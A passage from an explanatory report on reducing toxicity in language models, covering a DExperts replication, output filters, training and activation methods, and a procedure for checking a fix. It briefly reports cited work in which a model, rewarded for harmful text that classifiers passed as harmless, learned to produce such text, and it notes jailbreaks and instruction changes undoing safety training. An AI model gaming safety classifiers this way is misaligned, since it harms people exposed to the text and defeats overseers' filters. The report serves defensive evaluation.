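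The drop from 4.2% to zero is good evidence that the method suppresses openly toxic language in GPT-2. The ToxiGen result is harder to interpret, because the researchers did not run plain GPT-2 on the same openings. They also let the model write 30 tokens instead of 20, which gave it more opportunity to produce something toxic. But Perspective often misses hateful text that contains no hateful words, so the true failure rate could be well above 1.5%.

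Perspective was also not a fully independent scorer, because the expert and anti-expert models were trained on comments with Jigsaw's toxicity labels and may share some of Perspective's errors.

DExperts increased the average time per output from 0.2 to 2 seconds. Running three models of equal size normally takes about three times as long as running one, so a more efficient implementation could probably reduce the delay. Outputs on ToxiGen took 3.2 seconds, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of the prompts. A simpler explanation is that the outputs may have been longer, since a 50% increase in length would by itself raise the time from 2 seconds to 3.

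The replication did not score the quality of the text or test DExperts against hostile system prompts or personas. GPT-2 Small is poorly suited to such a test because it was not trained to follow instructions. The result therefore doesn't show whether the method would work when a user tells a modern chatbot to be abusive.

### Filters, training and activations

An output classifier checks a finished reply and blocks it if the score is too high. The simplest version is a list of banned words, but a ban on "kill" also blocks a discussion of killing cancer cells, an example given in the replication study. Trained classifiers make fewer mistakes of this kind, but they can still miss hateful metaphors, as ShieldGemma and Llama Guard did in research the study cites. In other work it cites, researchers rewarded a model for harmful text that classifiers passed as harmless, and the model learned to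 produce such text.

A developer could give a filter such as Llama Guard a policy that allows insults between invented characters but blocks abuse of real groups. The filter would need to process the conversation as well as the reply, and users could still disguise a real group as an invented one.

Training can make a model less toxic without adding a delay to every reply. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model criticises and revises its own replies according to written principles and then learns from the results. This resembles Liu and colleagues' review process, but the revisions happen only during training. However, a change of instructions may undo the effects of safety training, as *DecodingTrust* found with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

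One possible reason, described in the replication study, is that common kinds of fine-tuning may only suppress the parameters responsible for toxic text. The research behind DINM suggests this. DINM uses a single example to edit those parameters directly, and reportedly reduces toxicity further. But the same parameters may also help with harmless tasks, so a developer would need to test the model on those tasks too.

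Other methods leave the parameters unchanged and reduce activations. AurA, introduced in *Whispering Experts*, finds the neurons that best distinguish toxic text from other text and reduces each one's activation in proportion to how well it does so. According to the replication study's summary, AurA cut toxicity by a factor of up to 2.2 while increasing perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, by 0.72. That is a small loss of fluency, but the reduction in toxicity would likely be smaller in a typical model.

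### Checking a fix

A filter that blocks every reply scoring 0.5 or more for toxicity will always reduce the toxic share to zero when the same scorer measures the result. The following procedure tests whether a fix does anything useful beyond that.

1. **Separate the kinds of toxicity.** Sort the test prompts by whether they call for abuse of a real group, a real person, an invented character or the user. Set a goal for each. A developer might want no abuse of real groups but no change at all in insults between invented characters.

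2. **Rerun every condition with and without the fix.** This includes neutral requests, hostile system prompts, personas and jailbreaks. Draw new samples from the original model as well, with the same number of attempts, because comparing new replies with its worst old ones repeats the flaw in the Qwen test. Keep back some personas and attack wordings until the fix is final, so that nobody can tune it to them.

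3. **Use a scorer that played no part in the fix.** If Perspective selected the training data or Llama Guard filters the output, score the replies with something else. Detoxify is not an independent check on Perspective, because it shares Jigsaw's labels. A validated model judge is a better choice.

4. **Count wrongful refusals.** Send harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about the history of a slur or a gay user's account of a first date. Small error rates matter when toxicity is rare. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 replies are toxic, and a filter catches 90% of them but also blocks 1% of harmless replies. It stops 90 toxic replies and 999 harmless ones.

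5. **Test the role-play.** Have the model play both heroes and villains before and after the fix, and ask people who don't know which version they are reading to judge how well it stays in character. If both kinds of character get worse, the fix has probably damaged the writing in general. If only the villains do, the developer can decide whether the fall in toxicity is worth it. Villains who scheme should be among them, because a test with only loud, violent ones would miss the weakness that *Too Good to be Bad* found.

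6. **Read a sample by hand.** Take replies from every condition, including low-scoring ones and pairs from before and after the fix. Look for polite prejudice, flattery, broken sentences and refusals that no phrase list would catch. If a villain's insults have disappeared but the stereotypes behind them remain, the toxicity score will have improved more than the reply.
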